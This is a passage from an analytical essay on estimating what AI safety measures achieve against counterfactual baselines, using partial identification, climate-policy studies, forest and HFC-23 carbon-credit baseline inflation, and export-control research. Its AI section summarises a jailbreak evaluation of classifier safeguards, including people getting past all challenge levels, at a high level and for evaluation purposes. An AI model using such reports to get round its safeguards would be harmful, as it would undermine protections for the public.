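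Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they had no figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant, but the second model depends on variation in that number. The second model's result therefore deserves little weight until companies release better figures.

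The disagreement also affects Kwa's formula, which assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. If compute is scarce and researchers can't replace it, the exponent could be close to 1 instead of 0.69, and growth without safety work would be 14.1 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, for training and for running models, any of which could become a bottleneck. Freeing chips from safety tests would do little to speed up research if some other input was limiting it.

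### Reporting a range

When data and defensible assumptions don't settle on one answer, researchers can report every answer that is consistent with them. Economists call this partial identification, and the ends of the range are bounds. Manski's simplest version assumes nothing about the missing outcomes except that they lie between 0 and 1. The average outcome if everyone got treatment t then lies between:

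lower bound = average among those who got t × share who got t

upper bound = lower bound + share who didn't get t

The width of the range equals the share of cases whose outcome nobody observed. Suppose developers release 20 models and test 15 of them for dangerous abilities. Three of the tested models and two of the untested ones each cause one serious incident. If developers had tested none, the five untested models would still have caused two incidents, and the other 15 could have caused between 0 and 15, so the total would be between 2 and 17. If developers had tested all 20, the total would be between 3 and 8.

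Testing every model instead of none could therefore prevent as many as 14 incidents or cause as many as 6. Without further assumptions, a range like this always includes zero, so we can never tell from the data alone whether a measure helps.

Reverse causation can narrow the range if researchers know its direction. Suppose developers test the models they consider most dangerous, and their judgement is sound on average. Without testing, the 15 tested models would then have caused incidents in at least 40% of cases, the rate among the untested models. That is at least six incidents, which brings the total to at least eight when added to the two that the untested models caused. With testing, the five untested models would have caused incidents in at most 20% of cases, the rate among the tested models. That is at most one incident, which brings the total to at most four when added to the three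 that the tested models caused. Under these assumptions, testing all 20 models instead of none would prevent between 4 and 14 incidents.

| Assumption | Incidents with no tests | Incidents if developers test every model | Incidents that testing prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–17 | 3–8 | −6 to 14 |
| Developers test the more dangerous models | 8–17 | 3–4 | 4 to 14 |

The second row is more useful but easier to dispute. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people will believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Both rows also assume that testing one model doesn't affect incidents with another.

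For the whole world, the formula's range covers every possible outcome, because the share of worlds observed without safety measures is zero. Useful bounds therefore have to come from the parts of a model. In the growth example, suppose experts agree only that the compute exponent is between 0 and 1, and that safety work supplies between 0 and 10% of algorithmic gains. Growth without safety work is then between 11.1 and 14.1 times a year. The next table shows how much two measurements would narrow that range.

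| What researchers have measured | Yearly growth without safety work |
|---|---|
| Neither quantity | 11.1–14.1 times |
| Compute exponent, found to be 0.69 | 11.7–13.8 times |
| Safety work's share of algorithmic gains, found to be 5% | 12.0–13.0 times |
| Both | 12.7 times |

Measuring safety work's share would be more useful than measuring the exponent, because it would remove about two-thirds of the range rather than about a third. Any share above 5% would also establish the direction of the effect, whatever the exponent. A developer could measure the share by training small models with and without methods that came from safety research, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. The result would be an upper limit on what the developer would have lost, since engineers without those methods would have looked for others. To estimate the exponent, a company could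 give extra compute to randomly chosen research teams. This would provide a larger sample than comparing frontier developers, although a team's results may not hold for the whole company.

Several imprecise measurements can be informative together. If three developers found shares of 0–7%, 3–10% and 2–12%, and the true share was the same for all of them, it would have to be between 3% and 7%. If the three ranges didn't overlap, researchers would know that the share differs between developers.

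Climate economists have begun to use this approach. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) keeps the forecasts of different climate models separate instead of averaging them, because nobody has a reliable way to decide how much weight each model deserves. But it doesn't put bounds on the baseline. *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2026) lists the appropriate baseline path of emissions among the important uncertainties that Manski and his colleagues had left out.

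### When the direction is enough

One might object that few decisions need a precise estimate of the effect. In the example of the 20 models, tests prevent at least four incidents if developers test the more dangerous models. If each test costs $10 million, testing all 20 models costs $200 million. That pays for itself if the average incident does more than $50 million of damage, whether the tests prevent 4 incidents or 14.

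The objection is right for the many inexpensive measures whose direction of effect is clear. Insisting on a precise estimate would also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A credible lower bound is often available years before a precise estimate.

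But the lower bound of four depends on the assumption that developers test the right models. Without it, the range again includes zero. Researchers who want a measure to pass can also choose whichever assumption makes the lower bound large enough, a practice Manski lists under "conflating science and advocacy".

A government can still choose sensibly even if the direction of the effect remains unknown. Suppose a safety programme's net benefit could be anywhere from −$1 billion to $9 billion. A government that considers only the worst case would reject the programme to avoid losing $1 billion. Manski prefers to compare regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could turn out than the best available one. The maximum regret is $1 billion for adopting the programme and $9 billion for rejecting it, so his approach favours adopting it.

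A 12-month pause in frontier development might cost hundreds of billions of dollars in delayed benefits, so justifying it would require an estimate of how much it lowers risk, not just evidence that it does. A funder choosing between two programmes that both help also needs to know how much each one helps. Whether a measure helps can also depend on which outcome is considered. Under the contribution model, safety work speeds up capability but may still make each model much less dangerous, so a funder would need to know the size of both effects to decide whether the work is worth funding.

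## What experiments and natural experiments can show

A developer can copy a model, switch off a safeguard in the copy, and observe both outcomes. No one can rerun 2026 without safety measures, so researchers have to infer what would have happened to a company or country from other companies or countries. For the world as a whole, they have no other case to compare it with. The evidence gets weaker as the scale increases, which is a problem because laws and treaties operate at the larger scales.

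### One model with and without a safeguard

In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of its "constitutional classifiers", separate programs that screen what users ask a model and what the model answers. The company tried 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%, but in January 2026 Anthropic reported a newer version that adds only about 1%.

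Only the classifiers changed, so they caused the drop from 86% to 4.4%. But the test used a fixed list of attacks, whereas real attackers notice what fails and try something else. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model in February 2025, 339 people took part, and four got through all eight levels of the challenge in about a week.

Classifiers sit outside the model, so a developer can switch them off, but safety training changes the model's weights, so measuring its effect requires comparing two trained versions. In 2025 Huang and colleagues at Georgia Tech tried two kinds of safety training on an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Training on short, flat refusals cut its rate of harmful answers from about 60% to under 1%, but its average score on maths and science tests fell by about 31 points. Training on examples that reason their way to a safe answer lowered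 the average score by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers about 31% of the time.

How much capability a model loses from safety training evidently depends heavily on the method. Both figures also come from adding safety training to a finished model, and a developer who mixes it with the rest of the training would probably lose less. These results therefore don't give modellers a single estimate of how much refusal training reduces capability.

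O'Brien and colleagues went further in 2025 and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of it. This resistance matters most for open-weight models. The design is the cleanest of the three because the filtered and unfiltered models differ from the start of training. The models are small because few developers would pay to train a frontier model twice.

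### A laboratory trial with no AI as the baseline

Blocking a dangerous answer prevents harm only if the answer would have helped someone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices, using 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely.

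The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance.

The trial could not rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and AI users got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

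The baseline here is a world without AI. An estimate of what safeguards achieve needs a different one:

effect of safeguards = success with unguarded AI − success with guarded AI

The trial had no group with guarded AI. Its models ran with their safety classifiers off, so it comes close to measuring the first term, although the models may still have refused some requests because of their training. The trial also gives a rough limit on the difference, if we assume that safeguards can at best reduce AI users' success rate to that of people with only the internet. With an uplift of 1.42, perfect safeguards would then prevent 1 − 1 ÷ 1.42 = 30% of successes on a typical task, and 62% at the top of the range. Both figures are for novices using the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and today's models are much stronger.

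A trial with three groups (no AI, guarded AI and unguarded AI) would measure the effect of safeguards directly. It would need many more than 153 people, because the gap between the two AI groups is very unlikely to be larger than the one that a trial of that size was too small to detect.

### Borrowing a comparison from neighbours

Nobody can copy a country, so researchers look for others that resemble it. Suppose a country adopts a carbon tax and two neighbours don't.

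| Emissions (million tonnes) | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the tax | 98 | 100 | 91 |
| Neighbour B | 78 | 80 | 72 |
| Neighbour C | 158 | 160 | 160 |
| Three quarters of B plus a quarter of C | 98 | 100 | 94 |

A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole fall of 9 million tonnes to the tax. Difference-in-differences subtracts the neighbours' average fall of 4 million tonnes, leaving 5 million attributed to the tax. Synthetic control compares the country with the mix of neighbours that best matched it before the tax. The mix in the last row matches exactly. Its emissions fell to 94 million tonnes without any tax, so this method attributes only 3 million tonnes of the country's fall to the tax.

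Each answer assumes something different about what would have happened without the tax: no change, the same change as the average neighbour, or the same change as the closest mix of neighbours. The third assumption is usually the most believable, as long as the mix matches well over many years before the tax. The two years in the table are too few to be convincing.

Synthetic control is poorly suited to a leading AI developer because no weighted average of weaker companies can match the company with the best model. The usual check on the result is also weak with so few companies. Researchers repeat the analysis as if each untreated company had adopted the measure, then see whether the real adopter has an unusually large gap from its weighted average. With one adopter and five other companies, the adopter would have the largest gap by chance one time in six.

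### Searching 1,500 climate policies for breaks

Climate researchers have far more cases and still find this hard. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. With so many policies, almost every country counts as treated, and no untouched group remains. So they worked backwards from the emissions. In each of four sectors (buildings, electricity, industry and transport) they predicted every country's emissions from its economic output, population, weather and own trend. An algorithm then searched for dates at which emissions dropped well below the prediction, relative to other countries, and stayed there:

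log emissions = predicted level + lasting steps + error

They looked up which policies the government had adopted around each step, or break, only after finding it. They found 69 breaks, with an average cut of 19.4%, and 63 of them had at least one policy within a two-year window. Together, those 63 account for a reduction of 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2.

Of the matched breaks, 70% coincide with two or more policies, so we can't conclude that 63 policies out of 1,500 worked. British electricity, for instance, shows breaks in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013. Earlier research had given that price most of the credit. But over the same period Britain also tightened air pollution standards, held auctions for renewable power and announced the end of coal power. Stechemesser and colleagues say they can't rule out that one policy in such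 a mix is responsible for the whole effect.

Finding a policy close to a break is weak evidence on its own that the policy caused the break, because many matches would occur by chance. If the 1,500 policies were spread evenly, each sector in each country would have about nine over 25 years. A date picked at random would then have a policy close by between half and three quarters of the time, depending on whether the window runs one year or two either side. In fact, 91% of the breaks had a policy close by, which is more than chance would produce, and the difference is larger if governments adopt policies in bundles.

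The method can also miss small and slow effects. The smallest cut it can detect ranges from 4.5% to 13%, depending on the case. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London called the study the most sophisticated to date but thought it missed the combined effect of thousands of smaller efforts, which would explain why its total is so much lower than the IPCC's. Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London pointed out that most climate policies work gradually, for example by making new equipment more efficient. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics objected that the study gives no credit to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which created the carbon budgets and targets behind later measures.

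Ward's objection has some support from Arvanitopoulos and colleagues, who studied 3,917 policy instruments in 43 countries without searching for breaks. They found that long-term emission targets are associated with more effective climate policy. Such a target could have a large effect without producing a break in the data.

Filtering for large breaks probably exaggerates their size too. A policy that truly cuts emissions by 10% is more likely to pass the filter in a country where chance made the cut look like 14%. Stechemesser and colleagues estimated very similar sizes with a version of synthetic control, but they applied it only to breaks that the first method had found, so this check doesn't remove the bias.

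The general approach has held up in later work. Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, built a stricter search and used it to rerun an earlier study of European road transport by some of the same researchers. They broadly confirmed its conclusions and found further breaks that it had missed. They also showed that the method can reliably find only a window of years, not a precise date, because steps in 2015 and 2016 look almost identical in yearly data. The search is difficult because there are nearly as many possible steps as observations. By their formula, 41 countries over 21 years would have 738 possible steps, with 861 observations to choose among them.

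Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and perhaps four years of comparable scores, so a break search could detect only enormous effects. It would also miss safety measures that slowly change a company's rate of progress. It might work better for diffusion, where there are thousands of customers and repositories to count and some changes happen overnight.

### Eighteen days without two models

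In one such change, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and lost them three days later.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires an export licence for both, and Anthropic takes them down |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again |
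| 1 July | With the controls lifted on both models, access starts to return |

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the order required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive the models. The administration's reason, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, was that Amazon had reported ways to jailbreak the models and Anthropic had not responded seriously. The partial return on 26 June left Fable 5 restricted. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the controls on both models had ended.

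This is a promising case for studying substitution. Customers had no time to prepare, so anticipation is not much of a problem at the start. Researchers could compare companies that had moved work to Fable 5 with similar companies that had stayed on older models, and track what the first group did next. If those companies had been running 100 jobs a day on Fable 5 and ran 85 extra jobs a day on other models after the withdrawal, they replaced 85% of what they lost. The share of those extra jobs that went to open-weight models would be especially useful to know, because a measure that pushes users towards models nobody can recall may do harm.

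Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Using synthetic control, they also found a sharp increase in the use of tools for bypassing the block. A measure that looks drastic may therefore lose much of its effect within days.

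Nobody seems to have published a similar study of the June withdrawal, and one would be harder to do. Anthropic took the models down for everybody, so there is no unaffected country to compare with. Customers had only three days to start using the models, and those who switch that fast are unusual. OpenAI is a poor comparison because the government was reviewing its model in the same period. The partial return allows a comparison between organisations on the approved list and those left off it, but it lasted five days and the government chose which organisations were on the list.

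Axios reports that losing the models set back the cyber capabilities of US allies, so harm to defenders is worth measuring. Researchers could check whether organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software repaired fewer flaws in late June. A drop would count as a harm from the safety measure, to be weighed against any attacks the withdrawal prevented.

The case provides almost no evidence about the growth of capability. Suppose the order had stopped all AI research for the 18 full days between withdrawal and return. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every three months, that length would have been 13% below its normal path (1 − 2^(−18/91)). A model that would have managed 12-hour tasks would manage tasks of about 10.5 hours, a difference well within the error of a single test result. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the shortfall is 11%.

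Research continued, and the most likely direct effect on it was that Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best model for two weeks. If they made up a third of the research staff and worked at half speed for those 14 days, the company lost a little over two days of research. That would shorten a 12-hour task length by about 11 minutes.

The order may matter more by changing what developers expect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to tighten the licence terms again at any time, so a developer planning its next launch now has to allow for a sudden withdrawal. If companies respond by testing for longer or showing models to the government sooner, the order's effect continued past 1 July, and a study that treats July as a return to normal will miss it.

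### Chip controls and Chinese AI

US controls on chips have lasted much longer, and a few researchers have studied export controls with proper comparison groups. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually good one. In 2006 the US government proposed to restrict exports of 77 categories of goods that could help China's military. After a review it dropped 18, and the rule took effect in 2007 with the other 59. Chinese companies that had imported goods in the 18 dropped categories give some idea of what would have happened to importers of the other 59 without the rule.

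The rule cut imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5% and total imports of those goods by 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost supply. But the affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. The Chinese firms that supplied them with such goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies.

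This is strong evidence that export controls can push companies in the target country to do more research. It is weaker evidence about how much those companies achieved, since patent counts measure attempts and patents vary in quality. In choosing which goods to spare, officials also considered military use, American export volumes and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere, so the companies that imported the spared goods may have been under less pressure from the start.

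Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for nearly all American technology. The United States has added more than 1,300 Chinese firms to the list since 2013. Comparing listed firms with unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024, they found that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but didn't make firms noticeably more likely to fail. They couldn't see whether listed firms set up new companies to take over the business, so any revenue that moved to an unlisted sister company would count as a loss.

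In the study closest to AI, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers copied, or forked, language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major US policy events. Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference, 0.131, was largest around the chip controls.

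| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of restricted goods and of goods the 2007 rule spared | Research spending up 49.1%, patent applications up 41.3% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Chinese firms on and off the Entity List | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33% |
| Jin and colleagues | Chinese and American developers around US policy events | 0.131 more forks per project per week in China |

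Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association, and it is the least secure of the three. They infer a developer's country from the hour of day, which can't distinguish Beijing from Singapore or Perth. American developers are also a doubtful comparison group, because Chinese interest in open models was rising for other reasons, including a government drive for open-source software that began before the chip controls.

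The first two results can both be right. A company that loses its American suppliers may shrink while spending more to find replacements. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which firms on the Entity List also did more research or filed more patents. But none of the three results measures how capable Chinese AI models would have been without the chip controls.

That question is much harder to answer, partly because the controls kept changing. The United States tightened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024. A January 2025 framework would have added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and given 18 close allies preferential access, but in May, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the framework. These changes leave no stable period for a before-and-after comparison. Early on, Chinese developers could also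 still buy chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on them.

Synthetic control doesn't fix the comparison. The United States is the only country ahead of China in AI, so a mix of countries that matched China would have to include the country that imposed the export controls.

The controls may also have affected the data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners probably became more secretive about their machines because announcements had tended to lead to American restrictions. The paper's database gained fewer Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022, then more again in 2024, and its compilers think secrecy has had little effect on its coverage. Still, anyone who counted announced supercomputers before and after the controls could mistake secrecy for evidence that the controls had worked.

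Expert judgement has to fill the gap for now. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that limits on sales of chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's chip production. It argues that limits on the chips themselves have not stopped Chinese developers from building highly competitive models, though they may make it harder to run those models for many users. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes part of DeepSeek's success to flaws in how the United States applied its early controls. Both accounts are plausible, but competitive Chinese models don't prove that the controls failed, because those models might have been stronger or come sooner without them.

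### From one model to the world

Climate researchers can scale up their results fairly directly by adding emissions cuts together. Stechemesser and colleagues did this to calculate that if each of the 41 countries made one average-sized cut in every sector before 2030, the world would close 26% of its emissions gap.

Blocked misuse doesn't add up like that, because a person whom one model refuses can try another. In Anthropic's test, 86% of attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Suppose that 100 people each try one model at these success rates, that those who fail try a second model of equal ability, and that the two attempts are independent.

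| Which models have the safeguard | People who succeed | People stopped by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98 | – |
| One of the two | 87 | 11 |
| Both | 9 | 89 |

The paired test on one model suggests that its safeguard stops about 82 people in 100, but the safeguard stops only 11 if the other model is unguarded. Adding the separate measurements for each company's safeguard gives 23, about a quarter of the number the safeguards stop together. If an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards then appears, about 87 people succeed again, even though both companies keep running their classifiers and a new paired test would still show the success rate dropping from 86% to 4.4%.

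The effect of one company's safeguard therefore depends on which other models are available, and the set of available models changes every few months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which presents a model of decisions to hold back open-weight releases, recommends revisiting these decisions whenever export controls, rival releases or running costs change. It also notes that chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

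Capability losses at individual developers also can't be added up the way emissions can, because the frontier is the level of the best model, not a total across developers. Suppose the second-best developer is one month behind the leader. A safety measure that delays only the leader by two months delays the frontier by one month, because the second developer takes over. The same measure applied only to the second developer doesn't delay the frontier at all. If it applies to both, it delays the frontier by the full two months, or less if a third developer is close behind. Separate studies of the two companies would find a two-month delay at each, but neither would show which of these three effects the measure would have on the frontier.

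## Setting, reporting and auditing a baseline

No experiment can show what the world would be like without safety measures, so someone has to choose the baseline, and they may gain from the choice. Outsiders can check how many harmful incidents a company's models caused, but not how many they would have caused without safeguards. Raising the baseline is therefore the easiest way to make the safeguards look successful. In carbon markets, where a higher baseline is worth money, some project developers have set baselines too high.

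### Forest credits

REDD+ projects (the name stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) protect tropical forest. Their developers sell one carbon credit for each tonne of CO2 they claim to have kept out of the air. The number of credits depends mainly on a subtraction:

avoided deforestation = baseline deforestation − observed deforestation

In the first generation of projects, developers set the baseline in advance, usually by extending the past deforestation trend in a "reference area" they picked themselves. *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 projects with synthetic controls made up of similar properties nearby. Only one project, Maísa, had clearly lost less forest than its control, and nearly 40% of its 50,000 credits may still not have been genuine.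 Brazil had cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, so baselines that extended the earlier rates credited the projects with reductions that national policy had achieved. At Suruí, the only project whose baseline turned out too low, the developers had used a model of local land use instead of a historical trend.

Results were similar in six other countries. According to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which only 5.5 million (6.2%) were likely to represent real cuts in emissions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions.

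The industry disputed both studies. Verra, which certified the projects, called the studies "patently unreliable". It objected that the choice of control areas ignored forest type, farming practices and access to markets, and that the areas probably included land nobody was threatening to clear. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, several of whom work for a satellite-mapping company and one of whom was on a Verra advisory group, gave examples in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023). One Congolese project lay entirely inside a logging concession in dense rainforest, but none of its four control areas was in a concession and three were in savanna. For a Colombian project, removing one step in the selection of controls changed the estimate from 7,000 hectares of forest saved to 2,500 hectares lost.

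These are serious objections to the results for single projects. Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors. One was comparing the genuine cuts with the 89 million credits developers had expected instead of the 65 million they received. But correcting both errors only raises the share of credits that represent genuine cuts from the published figure of 6.1% to 9.8%. The rest of the defence depends on the choice of controls and on the claim that the satellite data missed much of the deforestation.

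Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) later tested that claim in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, which combined six evaluations of 44 projects. West is a co-author, but the six evaluations include one that Verra had called mostly reliable. A public satellite dataset used in several of the evaluations showed more deforestation inside the projects than the developers' own maps did, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. Most projects (36 of 44) did slow deforestation, but developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support, or about 4 times if the nine biggest issuers are left out. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* found that hidden differences between projects and controls are unlikely to account for the gap, although that study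 could test only 23 projects.

For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues could replace the independent inputs with the developers' own, one at a time.

| Inputs used | Avoided deforestation (% a year, median) |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.18 |
| Developers' figures for forest loss inside the project | 0.20 |
| Also the developers' reference areas | 0.64 |
| Also an estimate of what the developers' maps would show there | 0.35 |
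| Also the developers' forecasts, which gives the certified claim | 0.95 |

Forecasting added the most, followed by the choice of reference area, though the sample is small and the split is uncertain. Reference areas tended to be easier to reach than the project areas, and accessible forest is more exposed to clearing. Developers could also choose among several approved methods, and for four projects a different one would have given a result close to the independent estimates. Accredited auditors had checked all these baselines, so checking only whether a developer followed an approved method isn't enough. The auditor should also see the result under every other method the rules allow.

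Under newer rules, an independent body, rather than project developers, sets the baseline from average past deforestation across a whole region. Swinfield and colleagues welcome this but warn that regions may enrol just when they expect deforestation to fall. They would rather issue credits afterwards, by comparing protected forests with forests that nobody protected. AI has no comparable world without safety measures to observe, but a modeller can make part of this correction by rerunning a baseline with the chip prices and population that actually occurred, as long as the safety measure didn't affect them.

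### Credits for destroying a gas

Unlike forest developers, refrigerant makers could produce more of the pollution that earned them credits. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas and a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying it. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destruction at under €1 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. Nineteen projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of the scheme's total.

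Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several plants whose HCFC-22 output had been lower or more variable went on to make exactly as much each year as the rules allowed them to claim for. According to the study that Carbon Pulse describes, some plants did raise production in 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines, but other plants received too few credits, and the excess and missing credits nearly cancel out across the scheme. If so, the total effect on emissions was small, but plants still had an incentive to inflate their baselines.

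*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011) uses a simple game to show that better information wouldn't have solved the problem. Suppose a new factory would emit 100 tonnes, or 20 with a cheap filter. Without the credit scheme, its owner would have invested elsewhere and emitted 10. The regulator knows all this and threatens to refuse credits, but the owner builds anyway. The regulator must now choose between 100 tonnes without credits and 20 tonnes with them, so it gives in and issues 80 credits, as the owner expected. Emissions are 10 tonnes higher than they would have been without the scheme. If the buyers of the credits then emit 80 tonnes more, the total is 90 tonnes higher.

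The baseline of 100 tonnes is accurate once the factory exists. A baseline that started before the owner decided to build would be 10 tonnes and would justify no credits. An AI developer can make a similar claim about a safeguard on a dangerous model that it chose to train. Measured from the day training ended, the safeguard may prevent nearly all the harm the model could do, but the model and its safeguard together may still have added some harm compared with a baseline that starts before the decision to train.

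### National pledges with a movable baseline

Some governments pledge to cut emissions relative to a no-policy baseline, and Grant and colleagues report that some of them have indicated they might revise that baseline later. Suppose a country promises emissions 30% below a baseline of 100 million tonnes, which allows it 70 million. If it raises the baseline to 120 million, it could emit 84 million and still keep its promise.

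A country can have a good reason to revise its baseline, such as faster population growth than expected, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so just to make its target easier to meet. The Paris Agreement encourages countries to move away from targets set against a projected baseline. A pledge to emit no more than 70 million tonnes avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a projection. An AI company could likewise promise a maximum rate of harmful answers on a fixed test, instead of promising to be safer than it would otherwise have been.

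### Who gains from which AI baseline

No market pays AI developers per incident prevented, but many people have an interest in the answer.

| Who | What they would like to show | Baseline that helps them |
|---|---|---|
| A developer promoting its safeguards | The safeguards prevent a lot of harm | Many incidents without them |
| The same developer opposing a law | The law would add little | Few incidents, because companies would be careful anyway |
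| Other opponents of regulation | The law would cost a lot of growth | Fast and safe progress without it |
| Campaigners for regulation | The law is urgent | High risk without it |
| A government defending its record | Its policy worked and cost little | High risk and slow progress without it |

The table lists incentives, but people with an incentive to favor a baseline can still be right about it. The incentives in the first two rows conflict, so an auditor can do a simple check of whether a developer uses the same baseline when it advertises its safeguards as when it argues against a law.

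### When a rival's release moves the baseline

Some safety commitments depend on what competitors do. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could relax its proposed limit on risk if China sped up. A company's safety framework could similarly let it drop a safeguard if a rival released a comparable system without one. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that a company whose rival has no safeguard bears the full burden of its own but prevents little misuse. In the previous section's example, 98 of 100 people manage to misuse one of two equally capable models if neither has a safeguard, 87 if only one does and 9 if both do, so the first safeguard stops only 11 people.

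A clause that lets a company drop a safeguard when a rival lacks one makes "current measures frozen" ambiguous. Suppose a company with this clause in its framework has a safeguard, and a rival then enters the market without one. If the modeller freezes the company's practice, the company keeps its safeguard and 87 people succeed. If the modeller freezes the text of the framework, the company drops its safeguard and 98 succeed. A later law requiring both companies to have safeguards would reduce the number to 9, so it would stop 78 people under the first baseline and 89 under the second.

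If both companies have safeguards and both frameworks contain the clause, each company can claim the whole benefit. Each can argue that if it dropped its safeguard, the other would follow, and 89 more people would succeed. Together, the two companies would claim to have stopped 178 people, when only 100 tried.

If a company's framework lets it drop a safeguard once a rival has a comparable system, an auditor who only checks compliance with the framework would pass the company both before and after it dropped the safeguard. The audit should therefore record the safeguards themselves and the date on which the company uses the clause. Someone outside the company should decide whether the rival's system is comparable, because the company saves money if it is. A baseline should show results with and without the clause in use.

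### How climate modellers limit the choices

Climate modellers have developed ways to make a baseline harder to skew. For the CMIP7 scenarios, Van Vuuren and colleagues presented their first ideas in two webinars in September 2023. They sent a draft to about 80 volunteer advisers later that year and opened another draft to scientists and other users in May 2024. The paper describing the design then went through public review.

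Several teams used different models to calculate emissions from the scenario designs. The organisers chose one version of each scenario that matched its description and discussed their choices with likely users. The teams started from the same emissions record for 2023 and mostly took population and economic growth from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. These pathways are public, so a team couldn't inflate its population figures unnoticed to get a more alarming result. Others can use the published data to check the rest of the work.

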